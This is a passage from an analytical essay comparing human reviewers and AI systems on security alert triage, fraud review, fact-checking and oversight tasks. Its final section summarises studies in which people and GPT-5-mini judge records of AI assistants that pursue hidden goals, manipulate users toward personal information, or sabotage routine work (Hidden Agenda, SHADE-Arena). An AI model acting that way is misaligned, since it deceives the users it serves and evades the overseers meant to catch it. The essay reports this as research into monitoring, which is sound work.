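An AI that investigates alerts has to decide what evidence to look for and when it has enough. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tests these decisions with ALERT-BENCH, which replays four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network, including a staged attack. The AI starts with one alert and can search surrounding alerts and events before it closes or escalates the case. The test uses 1,247 alerts, 225 of which are part of the attack.

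The researchers tried five ways of organizing an investigation, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the simplest, the AI read the alert, ran up to three searches and gave an answer. This method did best, but it caught only 134 of the 225 attack alerts. More elaborate methods, in which the AI searched for longer, took a majority vote of several investigations or checked its own answer, all missed more of these alerts.

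A major problem was that the AI treated an empty search result as a sign of safety. In one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may mean only that the AI searched for the wrong thing. In four of the five methods, the AI also found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

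Asking the AI to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it corrected. With one method, self-review corrected 16 decisions and turned 79 correct ones into errors. The AI made most of these changes without any new evidence. With another method, self-review corrected 25 decisions and turned 132 correct ones into errors.

None of these failures came from a lack of local knowledge. For 199 of the 225 attack alerts, at least one of the five methods reached the right answer with the same model and the same data. An experienced analyst might have prevented many of the errors by insisting on better searches, but the researchers also prevented many with AIDA, a better-designed AI system they built. In AIDA, one AI agent investigates, a second challenges its conclusion and a third decides. The system doesn't count an empty search as evidence that an alert is harmless, and it requires more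 evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Using GPT-4.1 again, it caught 218 of the 225 attack alerts and raised only 12 false alarms.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the investigation. On a subset of 300 alerts, including 54 attack alerts, the investigating agent alone caught 50 of the attacks, as many as the full system. The other two agents reduced false alarms from five to one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Qwen3.5 9B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1's score on this subset.

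The benchmark is easier than it looks, though. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Somebody who knew this could do better than AIDA by escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest, which would catch 220 attack alerts with no false alarms. AIDA had to work out that these alerts were suspicious without being told, but the test gives little evidence about whether it can separate attacks from harmless activity that triggers the same rule. AIDA caught only one of the five other attack alerts.

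In a second simulated scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. But the researchers haven't tested it on data from a real company, and nobody has asked human analysts to judge the same alerts. The results don't show whether AIDA is better than an analyst, or whether adding an analyst would improve its results. GPT-4.1 is also old, and newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

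If AIDA's error rates carried over to a real center, people would have far fewer alerts to review. AIDA wrongly escalated 1.2% of harmless alerts. For the mid-sized organization with 4,500 alerts a day, that would mean about 53 false alarms, or nine hours of work instead of 750. Real attacks would add very little work if only about 0.01% of alerts were linked to one, as in the large center that Ndichu and colleagues describe. Analysts would have enough time to call the employee or the server's administrator about each remaining alert, but they would no longer see attacks whose alerts the AI had closed.

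### Contextual judgment and unfamiliar threats

Ndichu and colleagues cite a single study for their claim about the contextual judgment that analysts contribute. That study, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* by Kokulu and colleagues (2019), is a qualitative study of problems in security centers and does not compare analysts' accuracy with an AI's. It also predates the language models that security centers now use.

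Ndichu and colleagues cite no source for their other claim, that analysts recognize unfamiliar threats. They also acknowledge that there is little field evidence. Only 9 of the 87 main studies in their review used real alert data or took place in a working center. Two of those nine were Singh and colleagues' study of GPT-4 queries and an earlier Microsoft trial.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) is based on the assumption that analysts excel at identifying the most relevant context for an alert, but it doesn't test this. The researchers trained an assistant to suggest which information to look at, using simulated analysts because experts are hard to recruit. In a test with 13 people who were not security analysts, the assistant improved accuracy by 21.1%. The experiment can't show that professionals are good at choosing context, but it does suggest that software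 can help with some of that choice.

The university study gives better support for the claim about context, because it identifies a specific fact that analysts knew and the AI didn't, but it doesn't support the claim about unfamiliar threats. The analysts changed only two verdicts to more suspicious ones, and their knowledge of what is normal on campus mainly helped them recognize familiar, harmless activity. Such knowledge could also help someone notice an unusual attack, but it could lead them to dismiss an attack that resembles everyday behavior.

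A security center could test this by staging an attack of a kind new to both its analysts and the AI, mixing the resulting alerts with ordinary ones, and having the analysts and the AI judge them separately. Giving the AI the change calendar, asset list and old tickets in half of the cases would show how much of any advantage the analysts had came from records the AI isn't normally connected to. Letting only half of the analysts contact employees would show how much came from facts that nobody had recorded.

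## Fraud review: small experiments and simulated analysts

Fraud decisions are also hard to score because researchers never learn whether a refused payment was fraudulent. This is an example of the *selective labels problem*, in which the decisions researchers want to evaluate also determine which outcomes they can see (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

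It is hard to tell whether analysts improve on a model, because the company doesn't learn whether the payments they refuse were fraudulent. It eventually learns who was right when an analyst approves a payment that the model would have refused, but if the analyst refuses one that the model would have approved, the records don't show whether this stopped a thief or turned away an honest customer. If the company then trains its next model on these refusals as though they were all confirmed fraud, the model also learns from past false alarms, as *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out.

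Even with approved payments, it takes time to learn which were fraudulent. With card fraud, the cardholder has to notice the charge and dispute it, according to *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018). *Real-time dynamic graph learning with temporal attention for financial fraud detection* reports that confirmation often takes up to a month at Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company.

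Approving a random share of payments whatever their score would give a company an unbiased sample, but *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes the high cost of knowingly letting some fraud through. The company could instead have people investigate a random sample of the cases that software would otherwise handle alone. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past outcomes alone can't establish that an automatic rule is safe today. The same records could exist whether every payment approved this week was honest or every one was fraudulent, so the company must assume some limit on how fast fraud changes. Deng simulated random audits on three datasets, assuming that fraud didn't change. The method automated 67% to 84% of cases, but people still had to review 24% to 46%, including the audits.

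### When the less accurate analyst is worth more

Wrongly refusing an order costs a shop money, though less than missing a fraud. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, estimated both costs for a large online retailer. They put the cost of a missed fraud at three times the order's value, because the shop loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. They assumed that a wrongly refused customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning, which would lose the shop future orders worth three times this one. On these assumptions, a wrong refusal costs an average of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value.

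Suppose two analysts each review the same 100 orders of $100, of which 15 are fraudulent.

| | Frauds missed | Honest orders refused | Accuracy | Cost of mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst A | 9 | 6 | 85% | $3,180 |
| Analyst B | 5 | 15 | 80% | $2,700 |
| Approving everything | 15 | 0 | 85% | $4,500 |

Analyst B makes five more mistakes than Analyst A but saves the shop $480. At these costs, it pays to refuse any order with more than a 21% chance of fraud, so a good analyst will refuse many orders that are probably legitimate.

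The ranking, however, depends on whether wrongly refused customers return, as well as on the analysts' skill. If half of them never came back, each wrong refusal would cost $200, and Analyst A would be the better choice ($3,900 against $4,500).

### Professional analysts with a fraud score

Amarasinghe and colleagues used these costs in an experiment with the retailer's historical orders from autumn 2019. The retailer's model scored each order from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approved the 82.1% of orders that scored below 500 and refused the 3.2% that scored above 617. The experiment used orders from the *review band* in between, where about 15% were fraudulent.

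The retailer's entire internal team of three professional fraud analysts judged 500 orders in each of seven conditions. They could approve an order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. In the first condition they saw only the order's details, such as the addresses, the items and the card's history. In the second they also saw the model's score. The other five added an explanation listing six features that supposedly drove the score. Three of these explanations came from standard methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME), one listed random features, and one listed irrelevant features such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

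In the table, "revenue lost" is the cost of mistakes as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned, including future orders.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy (%) | Revenue lost (%) | Seconds per order | Escalated (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order details only | 76.6 | 9.5 | 79.2 | 5.9 |
| Details and score | 82.2 | 8.9 | 51.3 | 2.2 |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9 | 9.7 | 67.3 | 3.2 |
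| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9 | 10.0 | 65.6 | 2.8 |
| With LIME | 83.2 | 11.6 | 57.7 | 2.6 |
| With random features | 82.7 | 9.0 | 56.3 | 1.2 |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2 | 9.7 | 62.2 | 1.6 |

The model's score made analysts faster and more accurate, but the small reduction in lost revenue could be due to chance. Analysts caught about half of the frauds with or without the score. Their accuracy improved because they refused fewer honest orders, a mistake that costs less than missing a fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the score adds little to what analysts already know because the model relies on the same signals they do.

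The explanations slowed analysts down without improving their decisions, and real explanations worked no better than random ones. Yet analysts said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% when they saw only the score. They were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue, though the difference from the score alone could be due to chance.

Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that each escalated order took an extra ten minutes, so the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the details alone, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

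None of the conditions tested the model alone within the review band. Approving every order would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. If all orders had the same value, it would also have lost about 13% of revenue, so the analysts were probably worth more than that rule. We don't know whether they were worth more than a second, well-chosen cutoff on the model's score.

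The experiment also didn't measure the step where a person is most likely to learn something new. A senior analyst who receives an escalated order may research the buyer or call the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that this always leads to the right decision.

Such checks may also take longer than a payment system allows. Banks in Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, can hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which it goes through. In the *PixSim* simulation (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), 52% of alerts under one fixed rule expired before anyone resolved them. Matching analysts' shifts to the busiest hours reduced this to 2% without adding working hours.

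### How a more realistic design changed the result

The same three analysts had taken part in an earlier study by Jesus and colleagues (2021), which instead suggested that explanations were valuable. In that study, analysts became faster but much less accurate when they saw the model's score, and explanations restored much of the lost accuracy.

Jesus and colleagues had raised the share of fraudulent orders in the sample from 15% to 50%. Analysts could only approve or decline, each condition had 200 or 300 orders, and every mistake counted equally. Under the more realistic design, the score improved accuracy, but the explanations did not improve it further.

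Analysts who expect most orders to be honest may have judged the artificial mix badly. But Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from their study which change mattered. Both studies had only three analysts, so neither result is much evidence about fraud analysts in general.

### What investigators at a bank said

In *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, Gerlings and Constantiou (2022) studied a European bank that was testing a model on money-laundering alerts, more than 90% of which were false alarms. They conducted 23 interviews with investigators, planners, developers and others in 2020 and 2021.

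One investigator argued that manual review gives a "broader picture of the customers and not just the transactions", including where they live, which shops they use and what their usual patterns are. But the investigator wasn't sure what data the model had, and banks record addresses and card purchases, so a bank could supply many of these facts to a model.

The bank tried two arrangements. In one, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%. In the other, the model labeled alerts as high, medium or low priority and left every decision to investigators. One investigator said of the labels, "This influences me quite a bit", and another worried about mental bias. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest either hiding the score from investigators or giving them a more useful explanation.

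A dedicated team checked the alerts that the model had closed, but the study doesn't report how often the team disagreed with the model. Even the bank would have had trouble telling who was right, since banks rarely learn what happens after they report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

Breast screening studies measure how often radiologists overrule an AI and how many of the women in those cases have cancer. There appear to be no comparable public field data on human overrides in payments, insurance claims or anti-money-laundering checks, although companies may keep internal records.

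The nearest evidence is about alert quality. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. During one month of live use with three analysts, the share of alerts worth pursuing rose from 61% to 89%, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. These figures imply that false alarms fell from about 82 to 33 a month. If the analysts themselves judged which alerts were worth pursuing, the AI-written explanations they read may have influenced the results.

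The analysts also said they could watch a suspicious account for a few weeks if it had moved little money, because such accounts often show clearer signs of crime in that time. Waiting produces evidence that neither the analyst nor the AI had at first, but software could also schedule the second review.

### Fifty simulated analysts

To compare ways of routing cases, researchers need to know what each analyst would have decided about every case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) explains that companies don't have this information because analysts see only the cases where the model is less confident. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) therefore created *FiFAR*, a dataset with 50 simulated fraud analysts.

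The dataset contains one million applications to open a bank account, generated from real, anonymized ones. The program simulates an analyst's decision by taking the correct answer and changing it to the wrong one with a probability that depends on the applicant's details, the model's score and the analyst's assigned habits. For instance, some analysts follow the model closely, and others are more likely to reject older applicants by mistake.

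Researchers can use simulated analysts to test routing methods under hundreds of conditions, such as when half the team is absent. Alves and colleagues first tried a simple rule that refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next group to randomly chosen analysts and approved the rest. With a mixed team, the rule reduced the cost of errors by 16% to 19% compared with the model alone. Methods that tried to predict each analyst's mistakes did worse than this rule with mixed teams, though one did better when all the analysts had simpler habits. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* describes a later method that reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in tests with teams of nine simulated analysts.

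These savings don't show that real analysts would help. Suppose two applications have identical details, but one is honest and the other fraudulent. A real analyst who saw only those details could not tell them apart. A simulated analyst with a 20% error rate would judge each correctly 80% of the time, because its decisions start from the correct answers. It would pass the test that Alur and colleagues used to detect doctors' extra knowledge, but only because the researchers who simulated it built that knowledge in. They also chose the error rates, which determined how much could be gained by consulting people.

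Feedzai (2025), the fraud-prevention company behind the dataset, calls simulated experts like these realistic. They may well reproduce some human habits, such as inconsistency and bias. But Alves and colleagues say that a deployed system would need data from real experts, and that researchers should prefer such data when available.

### AI investigators and their disagreements

Since 2025, researchers have also built AI systems that gather evidence about a difficult case before deciding it, as a human investigator would. The system in *AMLBench* (2026) traces laundered money in real cryptocurrency cases. It starts with a few clues, looks up transfers, and uses each result to choose the next search until it can submit an answer.

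In *FIA Framework*, Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) built a similar system for credit card fraud using GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. If a purchase took place 500 miles from the cardholder's home, the system might write a program to map the past week's purchases, then use the map to check whether such distances are normal for this person.

The system reviewed the 1,500 transactions, out of about 500,000, that a conventional fraud detector had classified with the least confidence. Sensitivity across all transactions rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% on another, with fewer false alarms. Both datasets are synthetic, and no human analysts took part, so the results don't show whether people would have done better. But the system used only recorded transactions, so a case that one model classifies with low confidence may need a better search of the records,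 and not necessarily a person.

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, got the opposite result with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. The test used 60 simulated transactions, half of them fraudulent, that a conventional classifier had scored as uncertain. The AI investigator could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the accounts' connections, and similar past cases. It was right in 39 cases (65.0%), while the classifier alone was right in 43 (71.7%).

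Sharma also asked whether disagreement between the two could identify the cases that people should review. The counts below follow from the published results.

| | Cases | Classifier wrong | AI investigator wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both gave the same answer | 52 | 15 | 15 |
| They disagreed | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Disagreement was a good sign that the investigator had made a mistake, but not that the classifier had. The classifier was wrong in 25% of the disagreements and 29% of the agreements. A person who reviewed the eight disagreements and judged them all correctly would have raised the total from 43 correct answers to 45. A reviewer who got only six right would not have improved on the classifier's accuracy.

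Sharma then tried sending a disagreement to a person only if the classifier's score was fairly decisive. This selected two cases, and the investigator was wrong in both. The investigator was right in 67.2% of the remaining cases, still below the classifier's 71.7% on the full set. Sharma also designed the rule after seeing the results.

These percentages are rough because they come from only 60 cases. Two systems that made more independent mistakes might flag more of each other's errors. This investigator could see the classifier's score, and Sharma had instructed it to treat that score as the strongest evidence.

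Reading the investigator's reasoning may not help a reviewer find the errors. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) argues that language models contribute more to money-laundering review by giving investigators evidence they can check than by classifying alerts better. But Sharma's investigator often wrote a coherent justification when it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In one case, it cleared a fraudulent withdrawal of about 411,000 because the most similar past transaction was legitimate, even though the receiving account had taken money from nine senders.

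Under a rule that sends disagreements to a person, that case would reach a reviewer, who could catch the mistake by checking the evidence. The 15 cases that both systems got wrong would never reach one. Finding errors like these would take random audits like those Deng proposes, and the auditors would need information that the two systems didn't have, which they could get by calling the customer, for example.

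## Fact-checking AI answers: an experiment in which human review helped

Reviewers can sometimes improve on a more accurate AI even if they know nothing it couldn't look up. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people and an AI check the same sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini. AI developers still need such checks. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that in October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported claims to summaries at rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

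The 1,918 test sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one might state that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human-written examples. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotes, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. It did this 50 times per sentence, and software discarded attempts that broke formatting rules, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of attempts with that verdict became its confidence. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 attempts, the answer was "accurate"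 with a confidence of 0.61.

The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They weren't chosen for skill at fact-checking, but they could search the web. Their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote of about five raters per sentence 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%.

### Sending people the uncertain sentences

Jain and colleagues then used the human majority vote when the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's answer otherwise. The figures below for sentences with confidence above 0.62 are derived from the published figures.

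| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right (%) | People right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5 | 71.3 |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4 | 82.2 |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7 | 80.6 |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI gave about 169 right answers and the people about 200. Using the human answers there adds about 30 right answers, or 1.6% of the full set, which raises total accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The rule works because the AI's accuracy drops by 32 points when it is uncertain, while people's accuracy on the same sentences drops by only 11. (Jain and colleagues also give 84.7% for the same majority vote in an appendix. That would put people at about 87% on the confident sentences, still below the AI.)

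The AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where it was confident. The rule kept the AI's answer for those sentences, so even perfect raters could not have raised overall accuracy above about 93.5%.

### Evidence without a verdict

The checker had already searched the web for each sentence, so its output could also help the raters. Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments at the same time, each with its own group of about 72 people. One group worked unassisted. Eight groups saw different selections of the checker's search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", two outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

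The table shows the percentage of individual ratings that were right on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| Shown to raters | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

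Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to follow the verdict whether it was right or wrong, so most of the benefit disappeared. Showing the verdict with the confidence score also caused over-reliance. When raters saw only the verdict, their accuracy dropped on sentences the AI got wrong, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. Neither search results without selected quotes nor the debate made a clear difference. The debate gave raters so much text that they may have ignored it.

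Quotes without a verdict save the rater some searching but let the rater draw the conclusion. The quotes can be useful even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found the right page and misread it.

Warnings and the offer of extra pay didn't stop raters from relying too much on the AI. The researchers told raters repeatedly that the AI could mislead them. In a follow-up, they also offered to double the pay of anyone who got at least 80% right. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on sentences the AI had got wrong.

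The evidence that verdicts mislead is stronger than the evidence that quotes help. The improvement with quotes, from 67.3% to 73.3%, had a p-value of 0.023. With nine kinds of assistance to compare, at least one result like that would appear by chance roughly one time in five. Quotes were also not clearly better than most of the other kinds.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that 208 online participants considered source documents the most useful information when checking claims, whether or not the AI was right. But they used the documents less when the AI also explained itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the explanations in this experiment did not increase over-reliance. Jain and colleagues had earlier found that seeing the AI's verdict and certainty was enough to cause over-reliance. The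 newer result doesn't contradict theirs, because every participant saw both, so there was no comparison group that saw the documents without a verdict.

Experts may be able to use an AI's verdict without being misled by it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from long AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers knew the correct answers for 143 of the claims. The specialists first got 87 of these right on their own, and an AI agent got 104. After reading the agent's verdicts and reasons, the specialists got 115 right. They kept their correct answers on 19 of the 23 claims that they had gotten right and the agent had gotten wrong.

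These specialists had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's and were told to change it only if the AI had better evidence. Either condition, or their expertise, might explain why they resisted bad advice. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 claims, so the result may not carry over to ordinary text. After two more rounds with stronger agents, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%.

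### How practice changed the result

Jain and colleagues next collected enough ratings made with search results and quotes to take a majority vote. 264 people took part, and anyone from the earlier experiments could return. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, which raised total accuracy to 91.3%. That is about 67 more right answers than the AI gave alone. At the raters' average speed, each extra right answer took between one and a half and two hours of paid work.

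In a final round, the researchers again tested raters from the same pool, who were now more experienced, with and without assistance. The table shows accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, depending on who decided the 280 uncertain ones.

| Who decided the uncertain sentences | Total accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| AI | 87.7 |
| First raters, unassisted | 89.3 |
| Returning and other raters, with quotes | 91.3 |
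| Practiced raters, unassisted | 90.3 |
| Practiced raters, with quotes | 90.5 |
| Practiced raters, with quotes, reasoning and verdict | 89.3 |
| Practiced raters, with all of these and confidence | 88.9 |

Practiced raters no longer clearly benefited from the quotes. Seeing everything, including the confidence score, now reduced their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%, compared with 74.1% unassisted. In the earlier round, unassisted raters had scored 67.3%, so they had more to gain from the AI's help.

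This makes the 91.3% harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues compare it with the 89.3% from the first unassisted raters and find a statistically significant difference. But some of the raters who saw quotes had already practiced the task, and practiced raters reached 90.3% without help. The final round also had fewer ratings per sentence, which makes a majority vote less accurate, so its slightly lower figures don't show that raters got worse. At least some of the two-point gain probably came from experience.

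Practice may not be the whole explanation either, since people who were good at the task may have been more likely to come back. Some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. But in every version, letting people decide the uncertain sentences did better than the AI alone, even with only one practiced rater per sentence, which gave a total of 89.7%.

### What people added without private information

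The raters had never met the users and had only public information about the sentences. One advantage they had over the checker was that they could open the full pages, while the checker was given only short extracts from each search result. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters who saw quotes took longer because they followed the links, though the study didn't record whether they did. A newer AI that reads whole pages would remove this advantage.

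Raters also made different mistakes. In the 91.3% experiment, individual ratings were right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences, and taking the majority vote raised that by more than nine points. The AI's answer was also a majority vote, but all its attempts came from the same model, so a misunderstanding could easily recur in most of them.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) suggests that a second AI, though possibly cheaper than a human reviewer, cannot easily supply the missing independence. In that study, one AI audited another's verdicts on factual claims. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict about three times in five, compared with one in three by chance. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the two AIs' mistakes more independent. Shi and colleagues also found that people's errors overlapped less with an AI's than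 two AIs' errors did with each other.

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) found that people and GPT-5 each missed errors when checking chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical experts then reviewed 834 passages, most of them ones where the checkers had disagreed. They confirmed an error in 530 passages that GPT-5 had flagged and in another 173 where it had found nothing. At least 138 of those 173 had been flagged by one or more people. However, a single human check would have missed many of the errors that GPT-5 found.

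### Doubts about the labels and the cutoff

Other people had labeled the sentences and may have mislabeled some, so some of the AI's apparent mistakes may have been correct answers. Labelers and raters might, for example, trust the same misleading website. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the first raters got only about 30 more right than the AI. Correcting a wrong label that the raters agreed with and the AI did not would lower the raters' score by one and raise the AI's by one, so fifteen such labels, or about 5% of the 280, would erase the raters' advantage.

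Jain and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate. But labels in other fact-checking datasets have proved unreliable. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study were right only 60.8% of the time on their first attempt. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports that AI models' measured accuracy rose on two datasets of summaries when people reviewed the labels the models had disputed.

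Jain and colleagues also chose the cutoff of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on the same sentences they used to measure the improvement. A range of cutoffs below 0.74 beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on the exact cutoff, but the size of the improvement may be exaggerated. The later rounds used new ratings but the same sentences and AI answers, so they didn't test whether the cutoff would work on new material.

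### Stronger checkers

No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with a current AI checker. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, point out that the experiment covered only one type of task, and routing added little on average across the eight datasets that Shi and colleagues later tested.

One of those datasets comes close to a replication. In it, two newer models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered factual questions using web search. Shi and colleagues used a rule with no cutoff to tune, choosing the human answer if three raters agreed with one another more than the AI's five attempts did. The table shows percent accuracy on 240 questions.

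| AI model | AI alone | People alone | With the simple rule | Perfect router |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.2 | 80.4 | 89.6 | 93.3 |

People improved Sonnet's results by 4.6 points, a larger gain than the first unassisted raters achieved in Jain and colleagues' experiment. They improved Gemini's by 0.4 points, or one question, partly because there was less to correct in its answers. Even a perfect router would have gained only about four points over Gemini, compared with ten over Sonnet. On these questions, switching from Sonnet to Gemini would have helped more than adding three people to Sonnet.

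## Judging deception, unsafe plans and values: experiments with smaller gains

Sending people the sentences the AI was unsure about worked in fact-checking because the AI's confidence showed where it was likely to be wrong. Rishub Jain, who led that experiment, then helped run two larger studies of other judgments: whether an AI assistant is deceiving someone, whether a robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two replies a user would prefer. Both studies found many cases where only people were right, but little way to identify those cases.

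Xu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer 1,886 questions from nine datasets 20 times each and counted the most common answer as the AI's. They also recruited 424 people through Prolific, excluded four who failed attention checks, and used the majority answer of about three people per question. Participants could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them entirely, so the "people alone" answers may include some AI help.

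The researchers dropped one dataset because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to choose routing rules and tested them on the other 952. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Task | Questions | People (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) | Only people right | Only GPT-5-mini right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
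| Facts found by web search | 180 | 69.4 | 86.7 | 11 | 42 |
| Reading long stories | 180 | 61.1 | 80.6 | 16 | 51 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7 | 61.6 | 16 | 90 |
| Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 9 | 30 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5 | 19.3 | 5 | 11 |
| Hidden Agenda (manipulation) | 60 | 83.3 | 81.7 | 7 | 6 |
| Web of Lies (false claims) | 60 | 73.3 | 81.7 | 7 | 12 |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage) | 64 | 42.2 | 57.8 | 14 | 24 |
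| All | 952 | 49.9 | 68.9 | 85 | 266 |

GPT-5-mini was 19 points more accurate than people. People were right and the AI was wrong on 85 questions (8.9%), so a router that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have scored 77.8%. The best routing rule tested scored 69.3%, which was 0.4 points, or four questions, better than the AI alone. Three of those questions were about facts and one was about science.

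With 952 questions, the study had an estimated 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points. At the usual significance threshold, it would have a 5% chance of finding a gain even if there were none, so it could not distinguish a gain this small from zero.

The rule sent people only 9 of the 85 questions where they could have corrected the AI. On the other 76, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 70%, not far below its average of roughly 80% on questions it got right. Even the best possible confidence cutoff, which Xu and colleagues found using the correct answers, would have gained only 0.6 points.

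Confidence was least useful on the three deception tasks. They made up 19% of the test questions but contained 28 of the 85 possible corrections. Xu and colleagues tried 19 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence there, and all had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance.

### Social manipulation and technical threats

In the deception tasks, people and GPT-5-mini read records of AI assistants at work and judged whether their behavior was suspicious. Some assistants were pursuing a hidden goal. Xu and colleagues read the cases where people and GPT-5-mini disagreed and found that the two tended to catch different kinds of problems.

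In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation that GPT-5-mini missed, such as an assistant gradually steering a conversation toward personal information, but they missed technical threats that the model caught, such as suspicious links presented as study materials. In SHADE-Arena, people recognized behavior that resembled everyday fraud. GPT-5-mini was better at spotting sabotage inside routine work, which requires checking each action against the instructions for errors such as a wrong amount.

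This division makes sense, since most people have met someone manipulative but few enjoy checking long lists of transactions. But the evidence is limited, because only 13 conversations in the Hidden Agenda test set had one side right and the other wrong, and the researchers found the pattern by reading cases whose answers they already knew.

The SHADE-Arena labels are also doubtful. Xu and colleagues labeled a record deceptive if the agent had completed its hidden task and harmless if it had not. An agent that tried and failed to do something harmful would therefore count as harmless, and a reader who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. About two-thirds of the records were labeled deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would have scored about 67%, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5-mini and 42.2% for people.

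Shi and colleagues later tested whether the pattern could help with routing. They included it in instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, another small OpenAI model, along with other strengths that Xu and colleagues had attributed to people. The model read each question and assigned it to a person or the AI. Averaged over eight tasks, this routing did 1.1 points worse than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. On SHADE-Arena, it corrected a net one record out of 106. The idea that people should check for manipulation and AI for technical threats is a reasonable hypothesis, but it failed the one time it was tested as a routing rule.

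### Results on eight oversight tasks

The earlier example of opportunity (12.7%) and override risk (15.5%) came from the study by Shi and colleagues. The AI was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized Anthropic model. The 416 raters came from Prolific, and each human answer was the most common one among three raters.

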